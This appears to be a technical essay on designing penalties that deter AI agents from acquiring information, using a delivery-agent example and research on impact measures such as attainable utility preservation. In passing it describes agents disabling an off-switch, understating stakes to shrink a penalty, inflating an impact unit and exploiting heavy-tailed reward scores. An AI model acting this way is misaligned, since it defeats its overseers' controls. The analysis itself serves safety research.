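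This tail determines whether a larger penalty is a practical remedy. If rewards followed an exponential distribution with a mean of 10, about 8% of them would exceed 25, the break-even stake for a penalty of 10. Only about one in 72 billion would exceed 250, the break-even stake for a penalty of 100, so the larger penalty would hardly ever fail. The power-law paper also warns that few quantities follow a power law over their whole range. The sizes of forest fires, for example, may follow one up to a point and then fall off more quickly. A designer can't tell from records of small tasks alone whether large tasks also become rare faster than a power law predicts.

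The result also depends on whether the agent knows the reward when it decides whether to look. If it doesn't, it uses the average reward. Under the 1/R rule with a largest reward of a million, the average is about 14, so the camera is worth 5.5 and a penalty of 10 always deters the agent. If there is no largest reward, the average is infinite, so the agent looks on every delivery whatever the penalty, even though most deliveries would earn it less than 3.

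Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, found a similar weakness in a penalty that developers already use. Developers often train a language model to earn high scores from a learned reward function, and subtract a penalty proportional to the model's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model, the same divergence that appears in the proof above. If the starting model's scores are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme scores are not very rare, the trained model can reach an arbitrarily high average score with almost no penalty. When it produces an output with a very high score t in a small fraction k/t of cases, its average score rises by about k, and the divergence shrinks towards zero as t grows.

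These scores may come from errors in the reward function, in which case the outputs may be no better than before. Kwa and his co-authors examined two open reward models and found that the scores mostly looked light-tailed, with one ambiguous result, so they did not show the failure happening in those models. Their penalty applies to changes in behaviour, not to learning, but in both cases a rare and very large reward can outweigh a fixed penalty.

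### Stakes without an upper limit

If the agent's utility has no upper limit, no finite penalty is enough for every task, even if large stakes are extremely unlikely.

Suppose a package has a one-in-a-million chance of being worth a billion to the delivery agent and is otherwise worth nothing. The agent can't tell which until it has delivered the package. The camera is then worth

V = 0.000001 × 0.4 × 1,000,000,000 = 400

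A penalty of 10 or 100 won't stop the agent from looking. The designers could raise the penalty to 1,000, but the agent would still look if the possible reward were three billion. In general, if the penalty is c and the large reward R has probability p, the agent looks whenever R exceeds 2.5c/p. If utility has no upper limit, some possible reward exceeds this threshold however large the penalty is.

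Philosophers know this pattern from choices between a sure gain and a tiny chance of a much larger one. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) call a theory *reckless* if it recommends giving up any sure gain, however good, for an arbitrarily small chance of some large enough finite gain. They show that maximising expected value is reckless exactly when value has no upper limit. An agent that maximises expected value will give up a sure gain for a one-in-n chance of a prize more than n times as valuable. For an agent with a learning penalty, the sure gain is avoiding that penalty by not looking.

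Beckstead and Thomas argue that the alternatives to recklessness are also unattractive. One is *timidity*, on which a slight fall in the probability of a prize can sometimes outweigh any increase in its size. The other is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, goes further and defends the preference for tiny chances of vast value. He argues that avoiding it would, among other problems, make the ranking of our options depend on remote events we can't affect, including some in ancient Egypt.

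Designers need to know what their agent will do, which doesn't require settling what a rational agent ought to do here. An expected-utility maximiser with unbounded utility will accept any fixed penalty for even a tiny chance of a large enough gain. A bounded utility function would remove these cases, but the bound would then determine how large the penalty must be.

Unbounded utility can even make V infinite. The *St Petersburg gamble* gives a prize of 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on without end. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite. If the delivery agent's reward followed this pattern, each possible reward would add 0.4 to the value of the camera, and no finite penalty could outweigh the sum.

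*Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) reports that many decision theorists have concluded from such cases that unbounded utilities are irrational. Others keep unbounded utilities but rank the gambles without giving them numerical expected values. The paper proposes valuing the gambles with infinite numbers of different sizes, so that a 50% chance of the St Petersburg gamble is worth half as much as the gamble itself. Even then, a one-in-a-million chance of the gamble outweighs any finite penalty.

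## What changes if the agent pays for each unit of information?

A fixed penalty per observation costs the agent as much for a rumour as for a camera feed. Designers could instead charge for how much the agent learns, measured by the mutual information I. If each nat costs λ, the agent maximises

expected utility − λ · I

Economists call this model *rational inattention*. Christopher Sims developed it in papers from 1998 and 2003 to describe people who can't attend to everything. In most of the literature λ therefore stands for mental effort, but here the designers choose its value.

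The agent in this model designs its own clue instead of choosing from a list of cameras and passers-by. It decides how likely each result will be in each state, and its penalty grows with the average amount of information the clue provides. The delivery agent needs only two results, one that leads it to take route A and one that leads it to take route B. More detail would increase the penalty without changing the agent's choice of route.

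The agent also cannot reduce the total penalty by combining several observations into one, as it could if the penalty applied per observation. The information in two observations together equals the information in one plus whatever the other adds, so the total penalty is the same however the agent groups them.

Dividing the whole objective by λ, the price per nat, doesn't change which plan is best, so the stakes affect the agent's behaviour only through their ratio to λ. *Attention Elasticities and Invariant Information Costs* (Csaba, 2021) describes this ratio as payoff differences per unit of information cost. If the rewards and λ both double, the agent learns exactly what it learned before. A price per nat therefore has to grow in proportion to the stakes to have the same effect, just as a fixed penalty does.

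### What price stops all learning?

Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2019), in *Rational Inattention, Optimal Consideration Sets, and Stochastic Choice*, give conditions that a plan meets exactly when it is the best one for such an agent. Write P(b) for the overall probability with which the plan takes act b. Every available act a must then pass this test:

Σ P(s) · e^(u(a,s)/λ) / [Σ P(b) · e^(u(b,s)/λ)] ≤ 1

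The outer sum runs over the states and the inner one over the acts. If an act fails the test, the agent would gain by learning enough to take that act some of the time.

Suppose the delivery agent's prior for route A is p, which is above one half, and its plan is to learn nothing and always take route A. Route B is the act to test. If route A is open, route B earns 0 and route A earns R, and if route B is open it is the other way round. Writing x for e^(R/λ), the test becomes

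p/x + (1 − p) · x ≤ 1

Multiplying by x and rearranging gives

(x − 1) · ((1 − p)x − p) ≤ 0

Since x is greater than 1, this holds only when (1 − p)x is at most p. So e^(R/λ) must be no larger than p/(1 − p), which means

λ ≥ R / ln(p/(1 − p))

With the familiar prior of 60% and a reward of 25, the threshold is 25/0.405, or about 62 per nat.

The camera gives the agent the full answer, which carries 0.673 nats and is worth 10, so the agent won't buy it at any price above 14.9 per nat. The price must be about four times as high to stop the agent from buying any clue at all.

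The difference arises because each extra percentage point of certainty requires more information than the last. Going from 60% to 61% sure takes about 0.004 nats, while going from 98% to 99% takes about 0.042, ten times as much. With a reward of 25, both steps are worth 0.25. An agent that can choose how much information to acquire will therefore stop when the penalty for the next step would exceed its value.

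It stops when the next step costs as much as it is worth. If the agent learns anything, it ends up equally sure of whichever route it takes, and the probability that it is right is

q = 1/(1 + e^(−R/λ))

The agent learns nothing if the prior p is at least q, the same threshold as before. The table shows what the agent buys at a reward of 25.

| Price per nat (λ) | How sure the agent becomes | Information bought (nats) | Total penalty |
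|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.63 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 92.4% | 0.40 | 4.0 |
| 15 | 84.1% | 0.24 | 3.5 |
| 30 | 69.7% | 0.06 | 1.8 |
| 50 | 62.2% | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| 62 | 60% (its prior) | 0 | 0 |

Few real sources work like the clue that the agent buys at a price of 50, which points to route A 91% of the time and to route B the other 9%, and leaves the agent only 62% sure either way. If the agent could consult only passers-by who are equally reliable about both routes, a price of about 32 would deter it from asking any of them, whatever their accuracy. At a price of 20, such an agent would reject the camera but still ask the passer-by who is right 80% of the time. Her advice is worth half as much as the camera's but carries less than a third of the information.

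The threshold also depends heavily on how undecided the agent is.

| Prior for route A | Price that deters buying the full answer | Price that stops all learning |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18 | no finite price |
| 51% | 18 | 625 |
| 60% | 15 | 62 |
| 75% | 11 | 23 |
| 90% | 7.7 | 11 |
| 99% | 4.5 | 5.4 |

At a prior of 50%, ln(p/(1 − p)) is zero, so no price is high enough to stop the agent from learning entirely, but it learns very little when the price is high. At a price of 1,000 per nat and a reward of 25, it is right 50.6% of the time and buys less than a ten-thousandth of a nat. When the price is already high, doubling it cuts the amount learned to about a quarter. Whether designers should worry about what the agent still learns depends on whether a tiny amount of knowledge can do harm.

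### The charge has a ceiling and the value doesn't

Suppose the designers set λ at 62 because they expected rewards of up to 25. At a reward of 100, the agent becomes 83% sure which route is open, and at 250 it becomes 98% sure. So a penalty per nat that is too low fails gradually as the reward grows, while a fixed penalty fails all at once when the reward passes the break-even point.

But the total penalty has a limit that doesn't rise with the reward. Learning which route is open takes 0.673 nats at any reward, so the penalty for it never exceeds about 42. At a reward of 1,000, that knowledge is worth 400. In general, a clue that recommends one of n acts never has to carry more than ln n nats, so the penalty for it never has to exceed λ · ln n. To stop all learning at a reward of 1,000, the designers would have to raise λ to nearly 2,500.

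A price per nat bears harder on an agent that must find one option among many. Suppose n options are equally likely to be the right one. The agent then picks correctly with probability

e^(R/λ) / (e^(R/λ) + n − 1)

With a reward of 25 and a price of 5 per nat, an agent choosing between two equally likely routes is right 99.3% of the time, but an agent facing a safe with 10,000 possible codes is right only 1.5% of the time, even though learning the code is worth almost twice as much as learning the right route. The whole code carries 9.2 nats, so at any price above 2.7 per nat, learning all of it costs more than it is worth. A price per nat may therefore work well if the knowledge that designers want to block is like a long code, but the agent can get the answer to a yes-or-no question for at most 0.69 times the price per nat.

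### When a little information is worth nothing

In the model above, the first small amount of information gives the most value for its price. Radner and Stiglitz's theorem describes the opposite case, in which the first small amount has no marginal value, like the advice of a passer-by who is right less than 60% of the time.

When small amounts are worthless, demand for information comes in jumps. Suppose designers charge the agent 0.20 for each percentage point of the passer-by's accuracy above 50%, and let it choose her accuracy. Perfect advice then costs 10. At a reward of 24, perfect advice is worth 9.60 and less accurate advice is an even worse deal, so the agent buys nothing. At a reward of 26, perfect advice is worth 10.40 and the agent buys all of it. Chade and Schlee list this jump among the theorem's main consequences, along with the fact that nobody buys small quantities.

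The reasoning behind the theorem starts with an observation that carries no information, so the agent takes the same act after every result. If the observation becomes slightly informative, some results in each state become a little more likely and others a little less, and these changes cancel because the probabilities must still add up to one. So if the agent takes nearly the same act after every result, its expected utility hardly changes.

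This argument assumes that the results change the agent's beliefs only slightly. Chade and Schlee give an example where this fails, because one result can't occur when the observation is pure noise but is conclusive when the observation is even slightly informative. A traffic bulletin could work like this for the delivery agent. Suppose it never falsely reports a closure on route A, but reports a real one only 1% of the time. The agent will almost never hear such a report, but should switch routes when it does. The bulletin is therefore worth 0.4 × 0.01 × R, or 0.004R, and its value is proportional to the share of real closures it reports, even when that share is small.

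*A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* (De Lara and Gilotte, 2007) defines a measure of how fast an observation begins to carry information as its amount rises from zero. The measure depends only on the observation, not on the agent's preferences. If it is zero, the first small amount has no marginal value to any decision-maker. If it is above zero, then under general assumptions the first small amount has value for some set of payoffs. The passer-by's advice is an example of the second case, because it has value for an undecided agent from the start.

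How one measures the amount of information also matters, as Radner and Stiglitz remarked. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, considers a family of measures that includes the average reduction in uncertainty. If the decision-maker gets the most useful observation for each amount of information, the value of information never grows faster than its amount, and the first small amount always has positive value. If the decision-maker instead gets the least useful observation for each amount, the first small amount is worthless for almost every prior.

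The delivery example shows both cases: 0.02 nats are worth about 1.0 if they come from the best possible clue and nothing if they come from the passer-by. Counting in nats therefore does not make small amounts valuable unless the agent can also choose which nats it gets.

An agent that can buy only fixed reports may be easy to deter from small purchases, although its demand can jump when the stakes rise. An agent that can put any question to a search engine or a human assistant is closer to Whitmeyer's favourable case. The penalty per unit then has to be high enough to deter the agent from asking its most efficient question.

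### More information can be worth less

A penalty per nat would target the most valuable observations if more informative observations were also more valuable. Tuisov proves that the relationship between information and value can be arbitrarily weak. In his construction, an agent must separately guess two unknown facts. One is a coin toss, so learning it provides a lot of information, but a wrong guess does almost no harm. The other is much more predictable, but a wrong guess does a lot of harm.

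For instance, a driver has to guess which of two equally likely doors a customer will answer, and whether a bridge that has a 10% chance of being closed is closed. The driver gains 1 for being right about the door and 500 for being right about the bridge.

| Fact | Information (nats) | Value | Penalty at λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| which door | 0.69 | 0.5 | 69 |
| whether the bridge is closed | 0.33 | 50 | 33 |

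The fact about the door carries twice as much information as the fact about the bridge but has a hundredth of the value. With a penalty of 100 per nat, the driver would find out about the bridge but not about the door. Tuisov shows that reducing the loss from a wrong guess about the coin toss can make the value of knowing the toss an arbitrarily small fraction of the other fact's value.

In one kind of task, the value of an observation is proportional to the information it provides. The agent reports a probability for each state, and its utility is k times the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true state. Tuisov proves that when k is 1, the value of an observation equals its mutual information in nats, so for any other k it is k times that amount. The agent then acquires all the information it can when k is above λ and none when k is below it. Forecasting contests sometimes use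 this scoring rule, but the utility of an agent that delivers packages or opens safes doesn't take this form.

Designers also have to specify what the penalized information is about. A camera feed, for example, shows the colour of every passing car as well as which route is open. If the penalty covers everything in the feed, it may be thousands of times larger than the penalty for a one-word answer, so the agent will ask for the answer instead of watching. If the penalty covers only information about the routes, the agent can learn anything else from the feed without penalty. In both cases, the number of nats doesn't indicate whether the knowledge is dangerous.

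### What people do when information is costly

Economists have tested rational inattention on people, for whom acquiring information takes time and effort. In *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, Dean and Neligh (2017) showed students a screen with 100 red and blue balls and asked them to choose an act whose payoff depended on how many were red. There was no time limit, so anyone willing to count the balls could be right every time, but very few did.

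In one experiment, 52 subjects had to judge whether 49 or 51 balls in a set were red, when both were equally likely. A correct answer earned between 5 and 95 points, and each point added one percentage point to the chance of winning $40. Average accuracy rose from 67% at 5 points to 75% at 95 points. For 81% of the subjects, the choices did not conflict significantly with the general theory that people weigh the benefits of attention against some cost.

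They did conflict with a cost per nat. If everyone had paid the same price per nat, accuracy of 67% at 5 points would imply about one error in 700,000 at 95 points, but the subjects were wrong a quarter of the time. Averages can mislead because people differ in how hard they find the task, so Dean and Neligh also made 221 comparisons within individual subjects. Accuracy rose significantly more slowly than the model predicts in 66 of them and significantly faster in only eight. The published version (2023) also rejects costs proportional to mutual information.

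Another of their experiments comes close to testing the no-learning threshold. It varied the prior from 50% to 85% for 54 subjects, with a fixed prize of $10. The model predicts that someone who becomes 70% sure when the prior is 50% won't look when the prior is 75%, and will always pick the likelier answer. At a prior of 75%, 27% of the subjects predicted not to look always picked the likelier answer, compared with 7% of those predicted to look. At a prior of 60%, the figures were 35% and 0%. The difference is in the predicted direction, but most of the subjects predicted not to look still chose the other answer at least once in 50 trials.

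Despite these results, an artificial agent will respond as the model predicts if its designers write a penalty per nat into its utility function and it maximises that function. The experiments matter more for agents whose real cost of learning differs from the penalty their designers wrote down. They also suggest other forms the penalty could take, since Dean and Neligh got a better fit from a broader family of cost functions in which accuracy can respond more slowly to rewards.

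One member of that family charges κ times the average rise in −ln q − ln(1 − q), where q is the agent's probability for route A. With a prior of 60% and a reward of 25, κ has to be 30 to stop all learning. If the reward then rises to 1,000 and neither charge changes, an agent charged 62 per nat will be wrong about once in ten million deliveries, while an agent under this steeper charge will be wrong about once in 34. Designers can therefore choose a charge that keeps an agent noticeably unsure at high stakes, but the κ needed to stop all learning still rises in proportion to the reward.

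Researchers have tested the Radner–Stiglitz result in the laboratory. If one clue is too weak to change a decision, the promise of more free clues can make it worth buying, because the clues together may change it. In *Does Free Information Provision Crowd Out Costly Information Acquisition?*, Aycinena, Elbittar and colleagues (2023) tested this with 72 students in Guatemala and 84 in the United States. Subjects guessed whether a jar was red or blue, knowing that 60 of its 100 balls matched its colour. A correct guess earned 1,000 units and a wrong one 300. Everyone saw four balls for free and could buy up to five more, at a random price between 0 and 100 per ball.

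The researchers varied when the free balls appeared. A subject who has seen three red balls and one blue, with no more to come, should be 69% sure that the jar is red. Buying one or two balls is pointless, since even two blue ones would only make red and blue equally likely. With these payoffs, a risk-neutral subject should buy only if a ball costs less than about 6. A subject who has seen two red balls and will see two more for free is also 69% sure, but a single bought ball could now change the decision and is worth about 15.

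In comparisons between subjects, 53.5% bought at least one ball when free balls were still to come, compared with 34.5% when none were. When the same people faced both situations, the figures were 40.8% and 31.3%. When the first balls left the odds even, people were less likely to buy if they had been promised free balls, as the theory predicts. The theory was much less accurate about how often people bought. By the calculation above, they should have bought in about 16% of rounds with free balls to come and 6% without.

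A designer who relies on small amounts of information being worthless to the agent should therefore check whether it expects free evidence later, from its users or from the results of its own actions.

People learn less when information is harder to get. Ambuehl, Ockenfels and Stewart (2018), in *Attention and Selection Effects*, offered 584 subjects a payment to accept a gamble. Before deciding, subjects could check a list of solved addition problems. Most of the solutions were correct if the gamble was safe and incorrect if it wasn't. When the researchers made the list longer, each check revealed less. Subjects then made worse-informed decisions, and the size of the payment had more influence on whether they accepted. An agent under a heavy learning penalty might likewise rely more on what it can observe without penalty.

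People don't always balance the value of information against its cost. *A Check for Rational Inattention* (Howard, 2024) used millions of online chess moves to compare the benefit of thinking longer with the disadvantage of having less time later. Skilled players balanced the two, while weaker players spent too long on their moves. *Is Attention Produced Optimally?* (Bronchetti, Kessler and colleagues, 2023) found that people would pay more to make a task easier when accuracy earned more, but that the increase was too small.

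Some people want information that no visible decision depends on. Pierson and Goodman (2014), in *Uncertainty and Denial*, asked 300 people to imagine being locked in a room for an hour, after which they might gain or lose some money. On average, they wanted to know the outcome at the start, even though they couldn't act on it until they left, and this desire was stronger when more money was at stake. In a second survey, fewer people wanted to know when finding out cost more. Pierson and Goodman suggest that knowing helps people decide whether to spend effort on planning. The scenario was hypothetical, but an artificial agent that plans ahead could use early information in the same way. Designers who calculate V from the agent's final choice alone would miss this use and set the penalty too low.

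## Does a penalty that scales with the stakes solve the problem?

Designers who don't know how large a task's reward will be can let the penalty grow with it. They choose some measure S of the task's stakes and a positive number α, and for each observation they charge

c = αS

A *stake-relative penalty* equals αS, where S is the reward for a delivery. If α is 0.5, the agent loses 5 for looking at the camera when the delivery reward is 10, and 5,000 when it is 10,000.

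The penalty works as intended only if S grows in step with the agent's utilities. When we replace u with ku + b, V becomes kV. Suppose that S likewise becomes kS. The agent's net gain from learning then changes from V − αS to

kV − αkS = k(V − αS)

Since k is positive, this has the same sign as before. The agent therefore learns exactly when

V/S > α

and k appears on neither side. For the delivery agent V is 0.4R, so with R as the measure of the stakes V/S is 0.4, and an α of 0.5 stops it from looking at any reward. When rewards followed the 1/R rule, every fixed penalty failed in the largest tasks. This one fails in none.

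A penalty per nat can also scale with the stakes. If designers set it at 2.5 times the reward, the delivery agent gathers no information about the routes, whatever the package is worth.

### Which measure of the stakes?

The utility range is the easiest measure to obtain, because designers need to know only the best and worst outcomes. With this range as S, and exactly one route open, V/S is the probability that the agent's best guess is wrong. So α sets how large a risk of error the agent will accept before it looks. With two routes that risk is never above 50%, so an α of 0.5 is enough for any prior (at exactly even odds the agent is indifferent). With ten equally likely routes the risk is 90%, so the same α is too small whatever the reward, and the agent looks even if the package is worth almost nothing. An α of 1 is enough for any task with a finite number of states, since V is always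 less than the range.

If S is the value of perfect information, V/S is 1 for the camera and at most 1 for any other source. Any α above 1 therefore blocks all learning about the state, including plans that combine several observations. But with an α below 1, the agent still consults a perfect source in every task where information has any value. An intermediate α therefore rules out some sources rather than some tasks. At 0.6, for example, the delivery agent looks at the camera but doesn't ask the passer-by who is right 80% of the time, because her advice is worth only half as much as perfect information. The value of perfect information is also harder to calculate than the range.

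A third candidate is the expected utility without learning, max EU(a), which we can call B. Its attraction is that designers can apply it without calculating anything. They simply withhold a share τ of whatever the agent earns after looking. The agent then looks when

(1 − τ)(B + V) > B

which is the same as

V/B > τ/(1 − τ)

So a tax of τ leads to the same decisions as a stake-relative penalty with B as the measure and α = τ/(1 − τ). A tax above 40% deters the delivery agent from using the camera.

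Adding 1,000 to every utility raises B by 1,000 and leaves V unchanged, so the invariance proof holds for multiplication but not for addition. An agent that would otherwise stay idle has a B of zero, so it still gains from looking under any tax below 100%. If the agent expects a loss, B is negative and the penalty becomes a reward for learning.

The table shows V/S for perfect information in several of the earlier examples. To deter the agent, α must be at least V/S.

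| Task | S = utility range | S = value of perfect information | S = expected utility without learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| two routes, prior of 60% | 0.4 | 1 | 0.67 |
| ten equally likely routes | 0.9 | 1 | 9 |
| safe with 10,000 codes | 0.9999 | 1 | 9,999 |
| two wires, 60% sure | 0.4 | 1 | no α works (S is negative) |
| factory alarm, possible loss of 1,000,000 | 0.00009 | 1 | no α works (S is zero) |

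### Attainable utility preservation

One published penalty for AI agents contains a scale term, although it targets side effects rather than learning. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) considers agents whose designers may have given them the wrong reward function. If a factory robot breaks expensive equipment, for example, correcting its reward function immediately afterwards does not undo the damage. The paper's method, *attainable utility preservation* (AUP), penalizes an agent for changing its ability to pursue other goals, which the designers supply as a set of auxiliary reward functions. These functions can even be random.

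Write Q_i(s, a) for the most reward, after discounting, that the agent could collect under auxiliary function i if it took action a in state s. Write ∅ for doing nothing. Then

PENALTY(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

SCALE(s) = Σ Q_i(s, ∅)

and the agent maximises the reward

R(s, a) − λ · PENALTY(s, a)/SCALE(s)

Here λ is a weight on the penalty, not a penalty per nat. Turner and his co-authors divide by SCALE because the size of the auxiliary rewards is arbitrary. If the designers multiply every auxiliary reward by 1,000, PENALTY and SCALE both grow a thousandfold and their ratio stays the same.

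Adding a constant to the auxiliary rewards, however, raises SCALE without changing the differences that make up PENALTY, so the ratio of PENALTY to SCALE falls. As a measure of the stakes, B has the same weakness. Designers can instead set SCALE to the PENALTY of some mild action, which is also a sum of differences. Turner and colleagues prove that the agent's reward then stays the same under both kinds of change.

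The division does nothing about the size of the main reward. The same proposition in the paper states that if the main reward becomes kR + b, the designers must multiply λ by k to keep the agent's best policy unchanged. Suppose they multiply the main reward by 1,000 and forget to adjust λ. The agent then maximises

1,000R − λ · PENALTY/SCALE = 1,000 · (R − (λ/1,000) · PENALTY/SCALE)

The factor outside the brackets has no effect on what the agent does, so this is equivalent to dividing λ by 1,000.

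In the paper's experiments, agents moved around small grids. In most grids, an agent received a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square, which ended the episode. The agent can't collect any auxiliary reward after the episode ends, so PENALTY equals SCALE, leaving the agent with 1 − λ. When λ was above 1, it never went to the goal. In one grid, the agent could reach the goal only by disabling its off-switch, and a version of AUP that worked without a model of the grid left the switch alone only when λ was above 1. If the reward had been 1,000, λ would have had to exceed 1,000. When λ was small in another grid, the agent pushed a crate into a corner from which it couldn't be retrieved. Increasing the reward without changing λ would have the same effect as lowering λ.

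In later experiments, Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022, *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*) had to correct for the size of the main reward by hand. They let the episode continue after the agent reached the goal, so it could keep collecting reward for the same penalty. To offset this, they multiplied the main reward by 1 − γ, which was 0.004.

Designers can also look for a suitable λ by trial and error. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high value and lowering it until the agent does something useful, but the value they find this way suits only the reward they tested. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, drop the scale term and have λ rise after observed losses and fall after safe actions. A sudden large reward can therefore outweigh the penalty before λ adjusts.

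Scaling the penalty with the main reward has a drawback when the penalty is for side effects. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) weighs the task reward against a penalty for making other states harder to reach. In its examples, an agent crossing a room should walk around a vase, since the detour takes only a little time, but an agent making an omelette should break the eggs, because the reward for the omelette is large. With a fixed weight on the penalty, a larger reward can justify a larger impact. If the penalty grew in proportion to the reward, a very valuable omelette would justify no more broken eggs than a less valuable one.

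Designers of a learning penalty have to decide whether they want high stakes to justify learning in the same way. If they do, a fixed penalty already provides for it. If they are most worried about what the agent will learn when a lot is at stake, they need the penalty to grow. In AUP's notation they would keep the division by SCALE and multiply by the stakes of the main task:

R − α · S · PENALTY/SCALE

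### Misjudged stakes

The agent or its designers can calculate S from the agent's prior, even when finding out the actual stakes would require the learning that the penalty is meant to prevent. Suppose the delivery agent won't know what a package is worth until it reads the invoice, and rewards of 10 and 1,000 are equally likely. The average reward is 505, so the camera is worth 202, and an α of 0.5 gives a penalty of 252.50. The value of perfect information also depends only on probabilities and utilities that the agent has before it observes anything.

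A penalty that scales with the stakes also removes one reason for the agent to read the invoice. Under a fixed penalty, the agent may want to know the reward to decide whether to look at the camera. Under a scaled penalty, knowing the reward can't change that decision when V/S is the same at every reward.

The designers are worse off if they have to estimate the stakes themselves. If the true stakes are m times their estimate, the agent acts as though α were α/m. With the range as the measure of stakes and α at 0.5, the delivery agent starts looking once the true reward exceeds their estimate by more than a quarter. An α of 4 would allow for a tenfold underestimate. That may be enough for routine tasks, but if rewards follow a power law, an estimate based on typical tasks can be too low by a factor of thousands.

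An outcome that has no bearing on the decision can also distort the range. Suppose the delivery agent could drive its van into a river and lose a million. It never would, so V is unaffected. But the range rises from R to R + 1,000,000. Suppose too that the designers had set α at 0.3, so that the agent would look at the camera but not ask the passer-by who is right 80% of the time. With the river included, the agent doesn't look at the camera for a reward of 25, or even 25,000. It looks when

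0.4R > 0.3(R + 1,000,000)

which means when R exceeds three million. The penalty has become almost a fixed one again, because one outcome in the range doesn't grow with the reward.

The value of perfect information avoids this problem because an act that isn't best in any state or under the prior doesn't affect it. Designers who can't calculate it can partly fix the range by leaving out any act that is worse than some other act in every state, such as driving into the river. They can also use the largest gap between the best and worst payoffs within any single state. V can't exceed that gap, and payoffs that the agent gets whatever it does, like a million whenever it rains, cancel out.

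Neither repair helps with the factory alarm. Restarting the line is the best act if the alarm is false, so the designers can't leave it out, and the range still includes the possible loss of a million. With an α of 0.5, the penalty is half the range, or about 500,000, for an inspection worth 90. A very unlikely prize has a similar effect. When the package had a one-in-a-million chance of being worth a billion, the camera was worth 400, but the same α gives a penalty of 500 million.

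### Split tasks and understated stakes

So far the penalty has covered the same decisions as V, but an agent may be able to use what it learns in decisions the penalty doesn't cover. Suppose it has 1,000 packages to deliver by the same route, each worth 25, and the designers calculate S for one delivery at a time. With α at 0.5 and S measured by the range, the penalty for one look at the camera is 12.50. The look is worth 10 on each delivery, or 10,000 in total, if the agent wouldn't otherwise find out which route is open.

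If the designers calculate S over all the decisions that the knowledge could inform, the range is 25,000 and the penalty is 12,500, which is enough. When they can't foresee those decisions, they could instead penalize the agent by α times the stakes of each delivery to which the fact applies, for as long as it remembers which route is open. The agent then loses 12.50 and gains 10 each time, however many packages it delivers. The difficulty is that the designers have to know what the agent remembers.

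The early version of AUP in Turner's 2018 blog post, *Towards a New Impact Measure*, had a related problem. It added up penalties over the steps of a plan, so dividing the plan into finer steps could increase the total without limit. Turner later tentatively reported a reformulation that seems to give the same total however the plan is divided.

The agent might also gather information while its stakes are low and raise them afterwards. For instance, it could check the camera when it has accepted only one package and then accept 1,000 more. If an outside system subtracts the penalty and relies on the agent to report the stakes, the agent could also cut the penalty to a hundredth by reporting a hundredth of the actual stakes. An agent that calculates the penalty from its own beliefs gains nothing by misreporting them.

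Turner's post proposes safeguards against a similar kind of manipulation. Its method divides each penalty by an "impact unit", the impact of some very small action such as making one paperclip. An agent that inflated the unit could therefore do a lot of damage for a small penalty. To prevent this, the method imposes a penalty of 1.01 on any action that the agent expects to increase the unit. The main utility runs only from 0 to 1, so no action can gain enough to offset that penalty. As a further precaution, the agent can use the smallest non-zero unit it has ever calculated.

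A stake-relative penalty is multiplied by the stakes, S, so the agent would benefit from a smaller S. To prevent the agent from lowering its penalty this way, the designers should keep using the largest S they have calculated. The drawback is that after a single task with a reward of a million, the agent would face the same high penalty when it delivered a package worth 10.

Keeping the largest value also doesn't deter an agent from looking before it accepts its first large contract. To cover that case, S has to include the contracts the agent could accept as well as those it has accepted. For the earlier agent that could send up to 1,000 packages at a profit of 3 each, the value of perfect information is then 3,000, whatever contracts it currently holds. Designers who pay the rewards themselves can also take the figures from their own accounts instead of from the agent.

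### Stakes of zero and infinite stakes

If the same act is best in every state, the value of perfect information is zero. The penalty is then zero too, and the agent is indifferent between looking and not looking. A small fixed charge on top of the stake-relative one breaks the tie:

c = αS + ε

ε only adds to the penalty, so an α that blocked learning before still blocks it at every reward. But ε would not fix a measure that is zero when V is large, as B is when an idle agent could send 1,000 packages.

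AUP divides by its scale term, the impact unit, so the penalty is undefined when that unit is zero. In that case, *Towards a New Impact Measure* applies a penalty of 1.01 to every action except doing nothing, so the agent does nothing. This is safe but useless. One commenter on the post doubted whether an AUP agent could do anything useful, and pointed out that a constant penalty of 1.01 would meet all but one of the post's requirements.

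The opposite problem arises when rewards have no upper limit. Suppose rewards follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 and the agent doesn't know the reward in advance. The camera is worth only 4, but the range of rewards is infinite, so any positive α gives an infinite penalty. The value of perfect information is still 4, so the penalty could be scaled to that instead.

A penalty that scales with the stakes stops being usable when the reward follows the St Petersburg gamble, because V and S are then both infinite and V − αS is undefined. Designers can avoid this by deducting half of the actual reward after the delivery if the agent looked. Not looking is then better whatever the prize, because an agent that looked keeps 0.5 of it, while an agent that took route A without looking expects 0.6 of it.

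An agent that only compares expected values still can't rank the two choices, because both values are infinite. It would need either a rule that compares the choices prize by prize or infinite numbers of different sizes, like those in *Evaluating the Infinite*, which would value 0.5 of the gamble below 0.6 of it.

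## What does a bounded utility function achieve?

A penalty that scales with the stakes fails when the stakes are infinite. Designers can rule out infinite stakes by capping the agent's utility. Armstrong and Levinstein gave their low-impact AI the utility u − μR. They capped the task utility u, and wanted the AI to be able to get close to the cap without much difficulty. They left the penalty R unbounded, so that more impact always increases the penalty. All three choices also matter for a learning penalty.

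### The room left for improvement

Suppose utility runs from 0 for failure to 1 for complete success. Whatever an agent learns, it can't expect more than 1 afterwards. Without learning, it already expects B, the expected utility of its best act. So

V ≤ 1 − B

With an upper bound of 1, an agent that already expects a utility of 0.98 can gain at most 0.02 from learning, so any penalty above 0.02 deters it. An agent that expects 0.60 may need a penalty of 0.40. The delivery agent needs that much if a delivery has a utility of 1, because the camera makes its success certain. If the upper bound is a different number, that number replaces the 1.

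Designers need only one number, B, to use this bound. Like the value of perfect information, the bound covers plans that combine several observations. It also removes the problem of tiny chances of enormous rewards, since a one-in-a-million chance of any reward can add at most a millionth of the utility function's range to expected utility.

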